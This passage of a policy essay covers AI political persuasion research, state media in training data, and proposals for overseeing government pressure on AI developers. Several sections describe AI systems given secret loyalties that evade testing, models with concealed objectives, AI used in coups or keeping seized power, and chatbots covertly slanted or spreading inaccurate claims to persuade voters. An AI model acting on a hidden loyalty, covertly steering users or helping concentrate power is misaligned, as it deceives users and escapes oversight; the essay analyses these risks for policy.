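People can move a few points on these scales without changing their vote. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 23 will still vote for Trump. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments, with 19,145 people and seven models, that came closer to measuring how many people changed their minds. In the first, chatbots raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for immigrants without legal status by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds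 raised it by 13.5 points. The comparison somewhat favours the chatbots, because a seven-turn conversation takes far longer than the video and the researchers measured opinions immediately.

Researchers also disagree about whether conversation itself makes AI much more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with a model moved people about 3 to 4 points more than reading a 200-word message it had written. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

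### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied how they built and instructed their models, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made.

| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | About 1.6 points more | Larger models were more accurate, if all had the same later training |
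| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different fine-tuning by OpenAI | 3.5 points more | 12.5 percentage points fewer accurate claims |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies | 2.3 points more for open models, 0.6 for commercial ones | 2.2 percentage points fewer accurate claims for open models |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points more than "be as persuasive as you can" | The newer GPT-4o's accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent |

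Models were more persuasive when they made a greater number of checkable claims, with each additional claim associated with a shift in opinion of about 0.3 points. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinion by 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who had initially disagreed. Under those settings, about 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

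The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers instructed one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* likewise reported that chatbots were equally persuasive with true and false claims. A steered model could therefore persuade people with facts that all favour one side, and it would pass a government test that checked only for accuracy.

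However, more facts do not make every model more persuasive. Chen and colleagues used the same instruction about facts and found that it made little difference overall, but it reduced the persuasive effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from about 17 to 13 percentage points.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, without telling them whether their partner was human. AI moved participants' opinions on British policy by about 14 points, while elite competitive debaters moved them by about 8. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. These limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner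 had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were wrong.

The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. In a separate experiment, people gave more of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to AI than after talking to professional fundraisers, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

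A government could build a persuasive model without help from a leading developer. In the 2025 study, picking the best of several drafts raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat one version of GPT-4o. But a government cannot easily build a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use and trust.

### When users do not know about the slant

Openly partisan chatbots are a poor guide to the effects of a hidden slant, because people may be less guarded when they think they are just looking something up. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of a hidden slant on 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. The researchers told participants only that they would be using AI language models, but hidden instructions made the model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, liberal,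 conservative or neutral.

In one task, participants asked the model about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Their opinions on a seven-point scale mostly moved towards the model's slant, even when that slant went against their own party. The liberal model didn't increase support for liberal causes more than the neutral one did, because the neutral one had already moved people in that direction. In the other task, participants divided a city's spare money among four services. Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5.

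In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, participants who recognised the bias were swayed about as much as those who did not. By contrast, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less effective at arguing against people's economic misconceptions when they saw it as politically biased. The two results may be compatible. Fisher and colleagues did not randomly assign who would notice the bias, so those who noticed may have differed in other ways. Being told in advance to distrust a source is also different from noticing a slant partway through a conversation.

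Fisher and colleagues measured opinions straight after each conversation and then told participants about the deception, so their experiment cannot show whether the effect lasts. They also required at least three messages on each subject, while real users may never bring those subjects up.

The best test so far of ordinary chatbot use is a field experiment with 3,160 people, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). One group got a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy, but only when the subject came up naturally. A second group got an unmodified chatbot, and a third got the unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. After eight weeks, the secret arguments had had little effect on people's views.

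This is strong evidence that results from paid conversations overstate the effect of using a chatbot to plan a holiday or fix a spreadsheet, but weaker evidence that the effect is zero. If the three groups were equal in size, and people's answers typically drift by 15 to 20 points over eight weeks for unrelated reasons, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be roughly 1.3 to 1.7 points. A shift smaller than that could go undetected and still matter in a close election. The experiment also covered only one policy, and people would probably ask about a candidate more often in the week before a vote.

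### State media in the training data

A government can also slant a model's answers through the press it controls, as Waight and colleagues' earlier work on Chinese state media suggested. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the full version of that work, published in *Nature* in May 2026, measures how much of this material gets into training data and what effect it has. The researchers matched 3.1 million documents in a public training dataset to articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. These made up 1.64 per cent of the dataset's Chinese-language documents, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer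 could not remove the material just by blocking official sources.

To test whether such text changes a model, the researchers further trained an open model on it. After 6,400 scripted articles, nearly 80 per cent of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's answers. The original model had called China an autocratic country, but after training on 64,000 articles it called China a democratic one. The effect was smaller in languages that share fewer characters with Chinese.

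Commercial models' answers differ by language, as this would predict. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. On questions about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time on other questions. Across 37 countries that are each home to most of the world's speakers of their main language, models' answers in that language tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

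That last result is only a correlation, and people who write in a country's language may write more favourably about its government for reasons other than censorship. The retraining experiment makes state media a more convincing explanation, though nobody outside the companies knows how closely the experiment resembles commercial training. State media's share of the available text varies widely, and *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts it as high as 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur, a language of western China. Developers can filter some of this out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing Russian state propaganda, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses competing views on subjects such as gay rights.

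These studies measured what models write, not whether it changed readers' minds. Speakers of smaller languages might be more exposed than English speakers because they have fewer independent sources to check a model's answers against, but this is an inference.

### A rough calculation

Suppose a government gets a developer to slant a chatbot's answers on one issue. A conversation moves a user's opinion by 4 points on a 100-point scale, a quarter of voters have such a conversation, and half of the shift lasts until polling day. The average shift across all voters is then

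4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5 points.

Four points is more than Lin and colleagues found for presidential candidates and less than Hackenburg and colleagues found for policies. But both studies tested deliberate persuasion. A model that only leaves out an inconvenient fact might have a much smaller effect, and the eight-week field experiment suggests that the effect could be close to zero in ordinary use.

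Probably fewer than a quarter of voters ask any one chatbot about politics. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that about half of American adults use chatbots and that about 42 per cent of those users search for information with them. That is about 21 per cent of adults, and some of those people use different chatbots or never ask about politics. Still, NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) found that some voters had asked AI to research their ballot before the midterm elections, or even to choose for them.

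Half is also too high an estimate of how much of the effect lasts, except in the last few weeks of a campaign. About a third to two fifths of the effect remained after a month in the 2025 studies, and about 14 per cent remained after five to ten months in the 2026 study. If only 14 per cent lasted, the average shift would be 0.14 points.

If a conversation shifts support for a candidate by 2.5 points, 21 per cent of voters have one, and a third of the effect lasts, the lasting shift across all voters is about 0.2 points. For an unfamiliar policy, with a 10-point shift, the same share of voters and two fifths of the effect lasting, it is about 0.8 points. The calculation also assumes that each of these people has only one such conversation and that nobody on the other side responds. Repeated conversations could add to the effect, and a rival campaign could cancel it.

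None of these results measures votes. If 0.5 per cent of voters switched from one candidate to the other, the gap would change by one percentage point, because each switch takes a vote from one and gives it to the other. That would decide some very close elections. But an average opinion shift of half a point could come entirely from people who become slightly less enthusiastic but still vote as they always have. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point.

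### From the laboratory to an election

One reason to doubt a large effect is that people may not give political chatbots their attention. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) note that a person must receive a message before accepting it. Experimenters pay people to receive messages, but campaigns have to find people and hold their interest. Chen, Kalla and colleagues concluded that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democracies, because campaigns could reach voters more easily by traditional means, but they expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubted that people would choose to sit through long, fact-heavy political conversations outside a survey.

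People can also stop using a chatbot they distrust, and they hear about politics from relatives, television and the other party. An experiment removes most of those other sources during the conversation. Participants hear from them again afterwards, which may be one reason the effects fade.

Earlier fears about online persuasion give another reason for caution. After the 2016 American election, many people feared that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had swayed voters with messages tailored to their personalities. But when Hackenburg and colleagues gave models personal information about the people they were talking to, the models' persuasive effect rose by only about 0.4 points. In 2023 Eady and colleagues compared Americans' exposure to Russian influence accounts on Twitter in 2016 with changes in their attitudes and votes, and found no meaningful relationship. A small group of users,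 most of them already strong Republicans, had seen most of the posts.

A steered general-purpose chatbot would avoid some of these limits. A popular chatbot already has the audience that Russian operatives had to find, and its users ask the questions themselves. One changed instruction would reach all of them at once, and political opponents might never learn of it, so they could not answer it as they would a television advertisement. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying persuasive AI could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. An official with leverage over those companies could influence that decision.

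Rival chatbots protect users only if officials have not pressed all the suppliers for the same thing. If one model omits a corruption case and four others mention it, journalists will soon notice. A purchasing rule or licence condition that applied to all five could lead them all to omit the case, leaving journalists with no differing answers to compare.

The evidence indicates that AI can change opinions in a focused conversation, even when users don't know about its slant, and that a small part of the change can last for months. It also indicates that state-controlled media already affects some models' answers. The idea that a government could swing a national election by steering a chatbot is still a guess, and the best field evidence so far counts against a large effect.

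The biggest gap in this research is the effect of omission. The persuasion experiments tested models that argued for a side. An opinion scale may miss the harm when a model leaves something out, because a voter who never hears of a small party has not changed their mind about it. Researchers could test this by having a chatbot leave one party out of its answers for a randomly chosen half of volunteers, then asking all of them a month later which parties are standing.

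## Should this leverage be overseen independently, and by whom?

Independent oversight means review by a body that neither the executive using a power nor the company subject to it can direct or dismiss at will. American courts already fit that description, so the argument is about what to add to them. The case for adding something rests on four premises:

1. The officials who hold these powers also gain if they misuse them.
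2. Threats leave little trace.
3. Companies often settle.
4. Advanced AI could replace the people whose refusal now limits abuse.

### Do the premises hold?

Officials with a conflict of interest are easy to find. Emil Michael negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the risk assessment against it, and Andrew Ferguson runs the FTC's investigation of AI developers while co-chairing the president's AI task force. But holding two roles is not misuse, and how much an official gains depends on the demand. Any administration benefits when a popular chatbot describes it kindly, whereas an official gains little personally from making a developer improve its containment. There is therefore good reason to review demands that touch on criticism, elections or political opponents, and much less reason to review a dispute over delivery dates.

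Some officials' threats are easier to trace than others'. Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden, the senators behind a 2026 bill on jawboning (informal government pressure in place of a formal order), point out that private messages between officials and companies are hard to uncover. Courts also dismiss cases when officials leave office, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*. Brendan Carr and Pete Hegseth, however, made their threats in public. Judges then used both men's words against the government, so later officials will probably say less in public.

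Companies have sometimes fought government pressure and sometimes settled or complied. Senator Ron Wyden said in his office's *Wyden, Cruz Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights* that ordinary Americans "can't count on those companies to stand up to government jawboning". ABC paid first and sued later. Anthropic and Media Matters sued, while OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, possibly because they had fewer objections to them. Duffy observed that Boeing, Lockheed, Amazon and other companies affected by Hegseth's order said almost nothing about it publicly. A settlement doesn't prove abuse, since companies that broke the law settle too. But when a company settles, nobody may ever complain, so an overseer that waits for complaints will miss many cases.

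### When nobody has to agree

In 1972 John Dean, a White House lawyer, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax service, a list of several hundred of Nixon's political opponents to investigate. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in a safe. The plan failed because it depended on officials who were unwilling to carry it out.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that AI could remove this obstacle. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse, leak or strike. The report describes three ways in which AI could change that:

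- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, which would behave normally in tests and serve one person later.
- A few people could keep the best systems for weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking to themselves.

In one scenario, a popular president orders AI systems throughout the executive branch to put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks on legality. Officials resign in protest, but the systems replace them. In another, the military trains robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority when the two conflict.

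A government that cannot build an obedient model might use its leverage over a developer to demand one in a contract. GSA's first draft clause moved some way towards this by banning refusals based on a vendor's policies. But Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the greatest source of secret loyalties, ahead of government officials. An overseer that watched only the government would therefore miss much of the danger.

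One reason for doubt is that Forethought's analysis concerns AI that outperforms top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power and can control robots that replace soldiers. Forethought considers such AI far beyond the systems of 2025, but plausible within five or ten years. Less extreme political uses of AI, such as sorting tax files by political donation, don't require superhuman systems. By 2025, officials were reportedly using existing models to screen students' posts and research grants.

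AI might also refuse illegal orders more reliably than people do. A model trained to obey the law has no career to protect, and Forethought itself expects strong pressure for government systems to follow the law. But officials usually justify an abuse with a legal opinion, and a model would have seconds to decide a question that divided two courts for months in Anthropic's case.

Readers disagreed about what such a coup would mean for control of AI itself. A commenter on the version of *AI-enabled coups* posted on the forum LessWrong suggested that if an AI seized a country and handed it to the person who gave the order, this would at least be evidence that the AI did what its user wanted. The commenter still thought such an attempt very dangerous, because the plotter would have to trust AI systems with the takeover and could not easily use people to control them. A system with its own aims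 could then keep the power.

The most awkward objection is that a leader strong enough to stage a coup could first abolish the safeguards. Forethought concedes that this is a real risk, but replies that a leader could not remove some of them alone and may never consider a coup if no clear opportunity arises. The reply is plausible but hard to test. The premise about replacing people is a forecast, and it is a stronger reason to settle the rules early than to give a new body sweeping powers now.

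### The case against

Opponents of independent oversight can argue that it is undemocratic. Voters choose a president, who chooses a defence secretary, and both can lose their jobs if they govern badly. A reviewer whom nobody elected or can dismiss could block their decisions for years. Company executives have even less claim to decide how a country defends itself. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders accept part of this argument in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon*. They argue that the Pentagon may reasonably demand products that meet its needs, and that limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons should come from new laws, not from one company's conscience.

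Reviewing how officials use a power is different from setting policy. Congress passed the supply-chain laws so that the executive could keep saboteurs out of military systems, and an overseer can check whether an official used them for that purpose without deciding which model the Pentagon should buy. Such a review respects voters because it enforces limits set by elected legislators. The objection that oversight overrides elected officials does hold against a body of experts that could veto weapons or choose suppliers.

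Security officials also need to act quickly and in secret. If another company reports that users can make a model write working cyberattacks, as happened before the export-control letter of June 2026, a month's delay for hearings could be disastrous, and holding them in public would reveal the method to attackers.

But an official can act first and justify the decision soon afterwards. In an emergency, the US attorney general can approve foreign-intelligence surveillance and then has seven days to apply to the secret court that heard Yahoo's case. Under a similar rule for supply-chain exclusions, Hegseth could still have excluded Claude on March 3, but the government would have had to give a judge its reasons by March 10, whereas Anthropic waited until September 25 for a ruling.

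The surveillance court's record is also a reason for caution, because it refused only 11 of roughly 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012. Officials say they fix or withdraw weak requests before a judge rules, which probably explains some of the low refusal rate, but the court also usually hears only the government's side. An emergency review of a designation would work better because the company would know about it and could respond.

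Developers can capture an overseer, and AI makes this harder to prevent because few people understand the most capable models, and many of those who do have worked for the developers or hope to. HPE showed in its merger case how quickly a company can find advisers who know the right officials. The government can also capture an overseer by choosing who runs it or by underfunding it. A captured overseer may be worse than none, since an official accused of retaliation could cite its clean report as a defence.

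Long terms, bans on later jobs in the industry and published dissents would all make an oversight body harder to capture. Several bodies with limited powers and different appointers would also be harder to capture than one powerful AI commission, though they would cause some duplication and delay.

Finally, companies may describe any regulation they dislike as political pressure. The technology trade group NetChoice welcomed Cruz and Wyden's bill as protection for AI developers, and said that private platforms have "a clear First Amendment right to independent editorial discretion". A developer could stretch that argument to oppose a rule about what chatbots tell suicidal teenagers.

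An overseer can guard against this by examining the official's purpose rather than the burden on the company. A safety rule that applies equally to every developer should be upheld, even if one of them has criticised the president. The company should also have to obey an ordinary safety order during the review, so that it cannot use a weak complaint to avoid the order for six months.

### What existing bodies can see and stop

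| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal courts | The president, with the Senate's consent, for life | Records that the parties to a lawsuit must produce | An unlawful order, designation or demand |
| Congressional committees | Voters, then party leaders | Notices from agencies, testimony and documents under subpoena | Nothing directly, though Congress can change the law or withhold money |
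| Inspectors general | At large departments, the president, with the Senate's consent | Their own department's records and staff | Nothing; they investigate and report |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | The president, with the Senate's consent, for one 15-year term | Records from most federal agencies | Very little; it makes recommendations |

Of the bodies considered here, only courts can overrule a president who is determined to go ahead. But they can act only if someone sues, and a judge who defers heavily on national security may never test an official's reasons, as in the D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic.

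Congress can investigate without waiting for someone to sue. Just before Hegseth's deadline in February, the leaders of both parties on the Senate's armed services committee and defence spending panel wrote to urge him and Anthropic to keep talking. Duffy called the letter thoughtful but noted that senators could also have held hearings, demanded information or written a law. Republicans in Congress mostly stayed out of the dispute, according to NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry*. Congressional oversight is strongest when the president's opponents hold a majority, because a president's own party rarely wants to embarrass the White House.

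Notifying Congress helps only if legislators act on the notice. Hegseth sent six congressional committees identical letters about the designation, but the letters did not stop it. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a committee or a single chamber cannot cancel an executive decision by vote. Congress must pass a law, which the president can veto. Congress can still put pressure on officials. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found that the Senate's annual defence bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet its objectives.

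Inspectors general see more, because they work inside the department and can question its staff. But in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the legally required 30 days' notice. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the officials who had sued, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again. The defense secretary may also halt an inspector general's inquiry into some sensitive subjects, such as intelligence and military plans. And when pressure comes from the White House, investigators may be blocked, as the Pentagon's inspector general was in the JEDI inquiry.

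*Trump v. Slaughter* mostly rules out the obvious alternative, an agency whose leaders the president cannot dismiss, if that agency enforces the law. The GAO remains an option because it belongs to Congress. The president cannot remove its head, and Congress can do so only for specific reasons. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. So the GAO can examine how the Pentagon treated five AI suppliers and publish the comparison, but Congress cannot give it the power to cancel a designation. The comparison would still be valuable because a company alleging retaliation usually lacks records of how the Pentagon treated other suppliers.

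### The JAWBONE Act

The U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026), a bill by Cruz, a Republican, and Wyden, a Democrat, combines a right to sue with a public record of officials' contacts. As introduced, it would bar federal agencies and staff from coercing a broadcaster, an online platform or an AI provider into changing lawful expression. Coercion includes taking or threatening an unfavourable action, or implying that one might follow. Judges would weigh eight factors, including some that courts already use and some new ones, such as whether the official said that the message had no legal force.

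The bill covers failed attempts as well as successful ones, and the government must prove that any exception applies. A person who sues can recover actual losses and legal costs, but not punitive damages. A damages claim would outlast the official's time in office, which addresses one of the sponsors' complaints about current law.

It might have helped AT&T when the company tried to get the White House's records. If the government asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge may give the plaintiff 30 days to gather evidence, and 30 more if there is a good reason. That is more time than AT&T got, though it is still a short time to find one damaging email.

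Cruz said the bill would give standing to people whose speech the government had harmed, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). Congress can create a right to sue but cannot waive the Constitution's requirement of a real injury, so a chatbot's users would still face the problem that defeated the plaintiffs in *Murthy*.

For the public record, agencies would report at least every 120 days on any contacts with these companies about what the companies publish, broadcast or generate. A public website would summarise each contact and identify any request to change content. The leaders of two congressional committees would get the full reports at least once a year. A company could also file a complaint through the site, and the complaint would go to the agency's inspector general and to those committees within 15 days. Every two years,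 inspectors general would check whether agencies were reporting properly.

The bill's weak point is that the White House's science office, whose director works for the president, would run the website. The record would also exclude classified messages, and much would depend on staff reporting themselves. An official who intends to threaten a company is unlikely to log the call, but failing to log it would break the rules and give an investigator something definite to look for.

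The bill would reach some of the disputes over AI much better than others:

| Situation | Probable result under the bill as introduced |
|---|---|
| An official hints that a merger will clear sooner if a chatbot is kinder to the president | Unlawful, and the developer could sue |
| The Pentagon demands a model without the developer's usage restrictions | Mostly outside the bill, which exempts instructions about an agency's own official use |
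| The NSA asks a company to pause cryptography research | Probably outside the ban, which concerns what a model produces, and outside the log if classified |
| The FTC demands a developer's internal records | Exempt if the investigation is lawful and respects the First Amendment |

The bill is therefore well suited to pressure over a chatbot's politics but poorly suited to the largest dispute of 2026, in which Hegseth wanted Anthropic to lift restrictions on its military customers. That demand is very different from asking a company to alter a public answer, even if one could argue that his threat to cut off Anthropic's private customers went beyond official use.

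On September 16 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill 18 to 10, with three Democrats joining the Republicans. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, supported a remedy for censorship but wanted to remove the references to AI providers. She warned that an Energy Department employee who asked a company to stop its model explaining how to enrich uranium could be sued, because no federal AI law would support the request. Cruz disagreed but promised to work on the AI provisions. Cantwell's amendment, which would also have dropped the public record, failed 15 to 13.

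Cantwell's example overstates the ban, since a plain request isn't coercion, and the employee could add that the company was free to refuse. But "implying" an unfavourable action is a vague standard, so a cautious employee might not send the warning at all. Congress could fix this by listing a few dangers, such as help with nuclear or biological weapons, that officials may discuss freely as long as they log the contact.

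The bill has support beyond its sponsors. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026) urged the full Senate to pass it quickly, and the libertarian Cato Institute thought it was on the right track. By early December, the bill had not become law.

### Limits on designations and forced supply

A narrower approach is to change the powers themselves. Representative Sam Liccardo proposed an amendment to the Defense Production Act that would have stopped federal agencies from blacklisting a company for refusing to deploy high-risk technology. It failed in committee, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*. One objection was that Congress had not yet worked out its approach to AI and should not try to fit one into an amendment.

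Duffy suggested clarifying that officials may not use laws aimed at foreign adversaries for political retribution against American companies. Congress could go further with a short amendment to section 4713, which lets agencies exclude a supplier that might "manipulate" its product. The amendment would specify that a restriction the supplier openly discloses is not manipulation. The Pentagon could still buy from someone else, but it could not label the company a security risk for having the restriction. This would also remove the incentive to prefer an unenforceable promise to a working safeguard.

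The useful limit on the Defense Production Act would let the president give military orders priority for an existing product, but not require a company to make a different one. Officials would object that a war could require a modified model. Congress could allow for that with an order that expires after, say, 60 days unless it votes to extend it. These limits need no new agency and would take little money to enforce, since a company could sue if officials broke a clear rule. But officials blocked from using one power can turn to another, such as visas or export licences.

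### Rules on military AI and surveillance

If Congress decided what the military may do with AI, developers would have less reason to write their own limits, and the Pentagon would have less reason to fight them. The defence act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025, did little to settle this. It created an AI Futures Steering Committee to report to Congress by January 31, 2027. The legal research group LawAI noted that the committee has no dedicated staff or budget and might meet only three or four times before then. The committee is also part of the Pentagon, so it can advise the department but can't oversee it independently.

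The Senate's version of the next defence bill goes much further. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the text that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10. The bill would put into law the Pentagon's existing standard on human judgment over the use of force, and define what that standard means in practice. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and switch it off, and the system would have to record how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses, and could not use AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

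These rules would address some of Anthropic's concern about reliability, but they would not ban autonomous weapons. The text urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and it assigns testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon wanted to cut by two thirds. It is less specific about surveillance of Americans than rival proposals from Democratic senators, so Anthropic's other restriction would still rule out some surveillance that the law does not.

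Enforcement is also a problem, because if a soldier using AI software misidentifies someone, that person may never find out, and few others could show the injury needed to sue. Congress and the inspector general would have to do most of the enforcing, so the records and incident reports may matter more than the general principles.

Two other parts of the bill affect the government's leverage. The first would require competition when the Pentagon buys AI hardware and cloud services, and would give priority to technology from several suppliers, according to Traders Union's *Senate NDAA markup adds Warren-backed housing and contractor transparency measures*. Forethought also recommends using several suppliers, so that no single person or company controls enough military AI to stage a coup. But a department with five suppliers can more easily punish one of them. The second would create an oversight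 board for the Pentagon's purchases of shares in private companies and require briefings on them, according to Williams (2026) in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*. A government that owns part of a developer can press it as a shareholder without issuing a threat.

By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had cleared only its committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The two chambers had to agree on a single text before any of this could become law. On October 22 the Center for American Progress was still urging them to include strong limits (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).

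### The Congress of January 2027

Bills that have not become law by early January 2027 expire and must be reintroduced. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. Investigation is therefore the most likely change. A committee chair can demand the Pentagon's records on Anthropic without the president's signature, although officials can resist a subpoena for months.

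New laws will be harder because Trump can veto them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The annual defence bill is the best place to put them because members of both parties want it to pass. When Trump vetoed one in December 2020, Congress overrode him within days. Much of the Senate's text on military AI came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Republicans accepted it, so those rules have a fair chance of becoming law even if they miss this year's act.

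The JAWBONE Act's prospects are mixed after the election. Democrats angry about Carr's threats to broadcasters have good reason to revive it. But Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Commerce Committee, wanted AI providers removed from it, so a new version might protect television networks and leave out chatbots.

Congress can also use its subpoena power to put pressure on developers. A committee chair who dislikes a chatbot's answers about immigration could call its developer to a hearing every month, and the JAWBONE Act is aimed at the executive branch, not at legislators. Publishing a committee's requests to companies would be a reasonable safeguard against pressure from its members.

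### Published rules and tests for hidden loyalties

A developer that publishes how its models should behave gives outsiders a standard to check them against. Anthropic did this in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), which tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Such a rule makes it harder for the company to give in to an official, because it would have to change the text publicly or break its word. But the constitution covers only the company's general-access models, so a specialised government version could follow different rules. The company can also rewrite the constitution at any time. Forethought recommends putting similar rules into government contracts, where both parties would have to agree to any change.

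Publishing system prompts is useful but incomplete, as xAI's experience showed. A better rule would require a dated record of every change to a model's political behaviour, with the name of whoever asked for it. Outsiders could then ask why the answers about an election changed in October without needing to see every trade secret.

None of this finds a loyalty that someone has deliberately hidden, and ordinary testing is bad at finding one. If a hidden instruction takes effect on one in a million ordinary prompts, a random test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of triggering it. A 95 per cent chance would require about 3 million prompts. Yet a chatbot that answers a billion prompts a day would act on the instruction about a thousand times daily.

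Inspecting how the developer built the model is more promising. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The experiment tested one model with one planted aim, made by people who wanted to learn from the exercise, so a careful saboteur might hide an aim better. The result still supports Forethought's advice to examine training data and code as well as the finished system. At least for now, only the developer can give the access this requires.

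### Can embedded evaluators be independent?

Two developers began giving outsiders some of that access in autumn 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from the nonprofit METR would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

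METR's first results show the value of the access and the drawback of the redactions. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had until late 2025, and said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator controlled by Anthropic would probably not have published that. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, however, because it might help competitors. That reason is believable, but readers still cannot check the estimate for themselves.

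Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But banks are legally required to admit their examiners, whereas METR's access depends on an agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic therefore has more control over METR's future access than a bank has over its examiners' access. This gives an evaluator that wants to return the next year a reason to be more lenient when a judgment is close.

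The government can also put pressure on evaluators. Even if the FTC's inquiry into METR only seeks evidence, answering a broad demand could take a large part of a small nonprofit's budget. Officials might also discourage an evaluator from publishing embarrassing findings about a model that the military uses, or classify the findings.

These evaluators also may not be looking for political pressure. Their published work mostly covers dangerous abilities, research speed and containment. METR could find that a model had escaped its test environment without noticing that it had become less critical of a president. The agreed scope would need to include political tests and the right to ask staff whether any official had requested a change.

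Without a legal right of access, METR can publish criticism of Anthropic only as long as Anthropic keeps giving it access. Congress could make evaluators more independent by granting them that right, protecting them from retaliation, and requiring agencies to ask a judge before demanding their notes. A judge or another outsider could also decide disputed redactions, so that a company could protect a trade secret without hiding a concession to an official. The law would have to define who counts as an evaluator, and whoever licensed evaluators would gain leverage over them. Letting the GAO keep the list of licensed evaluators would take that power away from the president but give Congress some influence.
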